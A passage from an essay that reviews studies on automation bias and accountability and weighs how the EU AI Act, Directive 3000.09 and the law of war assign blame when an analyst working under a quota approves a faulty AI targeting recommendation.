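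Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found a similar benefit in a simulated combat task with 52 students. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment in which holding professional airline pilots accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. Perhaps accountability works only when people feel accountable, or perhaps careful pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

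In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) studied a task similar to the analyst's job. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, used software to choose five of ten job applicants. For each of two jobs, the software overrated two applicants and underrated one. One group read that the software could make errors and that they should check its assessments. Another read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to verify the assessments and explain their reasoning afterwards.

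The warning about errors led people to check more, while the message about responsibility made them feel more responsible but did not increase checking. People who checked more also chose better applicants. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the responsibility message. Still, it offers more support for the kind of awareness that Article 14 requires than for reminding reviewers that they are to blame.

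Kupfer and colleagues also describe a flight-simulation study in which people who had learned about automation bias performed better than those who hadn't. Two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. This casts doubt on two-person checks, although the EU's rule at least requires the two people to verify each match separately.

*When humans stop thinking*, by Le and Kunz, reports the largest recent set of experiments, six with 1,370 people in total, and concludes that a lack of accountability is the main cause of complacency about AI output. The experiments are hard to interpret. In the first experiment, people reviewed four AI-written social media posts, two of which contained errors. Some read that they had to verify the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, while the rest read that a basic check was enough.

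Le and Kunz assigned people to these conditions at random, but their main analysis used how accountable each person reported feeling. People who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent, and complacent people accepted more errors. But conscientious people might rate themselves as both more accountable and less complacent. For one of the two false posts, the estimated indirect effect through complacency was smaller than the estimated direct effect in the opposite direction, though the direct effect could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show that accountable people accepted fewer errors.

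Their fourth experiment is more relevant to a quota. The link between low accountability and complacency was clearest when people read a complicated procedure and were told that they had several other urgent tasks. In the other three combinations, the link could have been due to chance. But nobody had to do the other tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that accountability would help someone who has run out of time.

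Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability generally helped most when people learned of it before deciding and didn't know what their audience wanted to hear. The analyst does know that her supervisor wants the queue cleared. Punishing her afterwards could make her colleagues more careful, but it could also teach them to document their approvals better without checking more closely.

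The effect of accountability may also depend on having an authority figure nearby. Wilkins found only two earlier studies of accountability with automation, by Skitka's group and by Shah and Bliss, and in both the experimenter was present as an authority figure. He ran a test without one, using a computer game with 40 people. Half expected an interview afterwards, and their scores differed significantly from those of the other half. But he had told the other half that nobody was collecting data, which could have made them careless. He also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

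Operators might correct more mistakes if doing so took less effort. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A one-page summary of the evidence against each recommendation could help the analyst more than a reminder of her legal responsibility.

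### Twenty seconds and a quota

The table shows how each rule and position applies to the analyst's mistake if she honestly believed the recommendation, the man posed no immediate threat, and her superiors knew that about one in ten recommendations was wrong. The EU row covers the arrest and treats the postponed duties as already in force. The next three rows cover the air strike.

| Rule or position | Analyst | Commander or employer | Developer |
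|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No direct duty under Articles 14 and 26 | Probably in breach for giving her too little support | In breach if nobody could oversee the system effectively |
| Directive 3000.09 | Must act with appropriate care | Must use appropriate judgement, which is open to argument | Must design for human judgement, if the software is part of a weapon |
| Precautions in attack | Shares the duty if she helps plan or decide | Probably in breach | No direct duty |
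| War-crimes law | Probably not guilty | Hard to convict without proof of intent or knowledge | Very hard to convict |
| The operator must answer | Most of the blame | Some blame for the quota | Little blame |
| Blame follows control | Small share | Largest share | Share for the design |
| Responsibility gap | Perhaps not to blame | Perhaps only for choosing to use the system | Perhaps not to blame |
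| Developers and employers should pay | Pays nothing | Pays | Pays if the software was defective |
| Green | Should not have been the safeguard | Should have tested the reviews first | Should not cite human review as proof of safety |

The quota is good evidence of who had control. In an eight-hour shift, the analyst receives 1,440 recommendations, of which about 144 are wrong. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she has time for 48, even if she approves all the others instantly. Unless she can tell which cases are doubtful, those 48 will include about five of the wrong ones. However conscientious she is, she will then approve about 139 wrong recommendations a day if she meets the quota.

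Punishing the analyst for this mistake would therefore do little to prevent the next one. Most of the responsibility seems to belong to the commander who set the quota knowing the error rate. The analyst bears a smaller share if she knew her checks were worthless and never objected, and a larger one if she ignored evidence on her screen. If the developer had claimed an error rate of 1% when its own tests found 10%, much of the commander's share would move to the developer.

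Investigators can divide responsibility in this way only if they have the right records. For remote biometric identification, the EU AI Act requires logs that identify the people who verified each match. It does not require the logs to show how many other matches those people had to verify that day, or who set that number.
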